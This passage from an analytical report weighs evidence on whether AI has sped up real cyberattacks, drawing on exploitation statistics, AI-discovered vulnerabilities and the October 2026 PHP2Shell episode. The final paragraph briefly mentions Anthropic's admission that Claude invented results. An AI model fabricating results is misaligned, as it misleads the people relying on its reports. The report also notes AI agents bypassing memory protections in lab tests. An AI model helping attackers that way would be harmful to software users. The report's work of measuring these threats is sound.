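Some of the 12 samples have little to do with AI. The recipe application used AI as bait, and Unit 42 included another sample because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-themed lures. Eight of the 12 are versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers think a language model partly wrote. Unit 42 suggests that FunkSec's developers used AI, citing the seven versions they made in six days. That is plausible, but a programmer making small changes by hand could easily produce one version a day.

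### Time from disclosure to attack

If AI lets attackers turn published flaws into exploits, the time between disclosure and attack should shrink. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows the age of flaws when someone first recorded an attack on them.

| First known attack, counted from CVE publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
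| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 days to 1 year | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1 to 4 years | 209 (23.6%) | 93 (18.8%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The top row shows no sign that AI is making attacks happen earlier. The share of flaws attacked on or before the day they were published rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29.0% in 2025, then fell back to about its 2024 level.

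The second row shows that attackers started using 75 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in the whole of 2025. But VulnCheck's figures imply that the CVE catalogue was also growing about 50% faster than in 2025. After allowing for this, the increase is only about a quarter. That is consistent with AI helping attackers to exploit newly published flaws, but it could also be due to chance.

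Rapid7 reported much faster exploitation than VulnCheck. It found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), and that attackers took an average of three days to exploit serious flaws (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). In VulnCheck's data, only 39% of the flaws came under attack within a month. The two companies are probably counting different things, since VulnCheck includes old flaws with no previously observed attacks.

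The number of exploited flaws varies by source. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 in its own catalogue and 82 in the US government cybersecurity agency's catalogue. Comparing an old figure from one list with a new figure from another could therefore show a sixfold increase even if exploitation had not risen.

Recorded exploitation has risen much less than disclosure. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that the number of published flaws grew by 105% in a year, while additions to the government's list of exploited flaws grew by 37%. Microsoft's October 2026 release covered 1,415 flaws, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited one of the 1,415.

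### Whether AI caused the change

The case that AI has added to real attacks is strongest for zero-days. According to Otto, Google counted an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August alone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. The flaws AI finds are also often valuable to attackers. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of them let an attacker run code remotely.

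The timing fits, but August is a single month, and several attacks by one group could explain much of the jump from 11 to 22. Defenders also use AI to examine suspicious activity, so they may be noticing zero-days they would have missed in 2025, and the count alone is not enough to tell whether attackers or detection improved.

AI has clearly increased the number of flaws that defenders find and publish. VulnCheck linked 1,061 CVE entries to AI discovery and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for new CVE entries in general. Anthropic's programme for securing software with Mythos Preview produced more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become CVE entries and one had come under attack. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI is so far helping vulnerability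 research more than exploitation.

That may well be right, but the falling share of exploited flaws doesn't prove it. If the number of published flaws doubles and the number under attack rises by 37%, the share falls by about a third while defenders still face more attacks. Whether AI discovered a flaw is also separate from whether someone used AI to exploit it. The attackers behind exploit_agent could use AI against any patched flaw, including one a person found.

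Rapid7's incident data give a rough upper limit on how much AI has increased the number of incidents. Townsend reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. If none of these would have happened without AI, the increase was 8/92, or about 9%. If investigators noticed AI in only half the cases that involved it, the limit would be 16/84, or about 19%. Neither figure includes the extra damage AI may have done in incidents that would have happened anyway.

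Mandiant, Google's incident investigation team, made a similar judgement about 2025. It does not consider that the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and it attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

A general speed-up in attacks across all software could have many explanations, so better evidence would come from comparing flaws that AI makes easier to exploit with flaws where it helps less. AI would be a likely cause if attacks on open-source programs, whose patches anyone can read, had sped up much more than attacks on closed-source programs.

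### The PHP scare of October 2026

In 2024, researchers found bugs that looked worrying in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The bugs remained unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts how the security team Calif then used AI to help develop working exploits. The PHP Foundation released patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, on October 21, 2026.

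Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on October 17, days before patches were released, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

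The main obstacle was an ordinary protection that places a program's data at unpredictable addresses in memory. An exploit that relies on knowing an address may work in a test set-up but fail on a normal server. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), VulnCheck's Spencer McIntyre called many of the circulating exploits "garbage and nonfunctional". VulnCheck's team found a way past the protection, but McIntyre said this was far from trivial and that he knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could do it.

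The first few days were quiet even though few vulnerable services had been patched. On October 22, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones. The difficulty of writing a reliable exploit must have protected most of the unpatched services.

By October 26, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Four days later, Whittaker wrote that the feared wave of website hacks had largely been averted. Targeted attacks are harder to rule out. Greig quotes Google's John Hultquist as saying that limited exploitation might already have begun, although Google had not confirmed any.

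In this case, AI helped experts more than script kiddies. Calif's experts used it to exploit bugs that others had given up on. Within days of the patches, other people had posted hundreds of supposed exploits, but most didn't work and were probably AI-generated, according to Otto, so a script kiddie who downloaded one would usually have gained nothing.

This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory results, in which agents bypassed similar protections dozens of times. The best models were restricted or filtered, which would have stopped many attackers. But GLM-5.3 was available to anyone and had bypassed Firefox's protections that autumn. Perhaps nobody with the necessary skill and money tried it on PHP, or the attempts failed. Someone may also have succeeded and kept the exploit for a few valuable targets.

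### What the records leave out

Companies can report only the attacks they catch. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not what they do with another company's model or one running on their own computer. The Amazon and Google cases became known partly because the attackers left their files on servers that outsiders could reach. More careful attackers may use AI just as much, or more effectively, without anyone finding out.

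On the other hand, AI could be overrepresented among the attacks that defenders notice. Google's analysts say that fully autonomous attacks leave a lot of traces, which makes them easier to detect than a stealthy human intruder.

Victims can usually see what an exploit did to their systems, but seldom who or what wrote it. Even with the attacker's source code, AWS had to infer AI's role partly from signs such as redundant comments and simplistic design. Inexperienced programmers also write code like that, and code from newer models may show fewer of these signs.

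The word "exploitation" adds to the confusion. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher whom Greig interviewed, pointed out that some companies use it for successful attacks and others for any attempt, including attempts that could never work. During the PHP scare, the security company Sophos reported successful exploitation, then retracted the claim, saying it had seen only a few failed attempts. Counts of public exploits have the same problem. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that the most common reason VulnCheck's researchers reject a supposed exploit on the code-sharing site GitHub is that it contains no exploit code.

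Most of these sources have something to sell. Cisco's post about the rise in vulnerabilities recommends Cisco products for protection until a patch is available. Reassuring claims can also be marketing, as when Unit 42 says that Palo Alto Networks products blocked every AI-linked sample that would otherwise have reached a customer. Anthropic argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to spies also make it crucial for defence. The most credible details are probably those that weaken a company's own case, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results and Rapid7's finding that AI appeared in only 8% of incidents.
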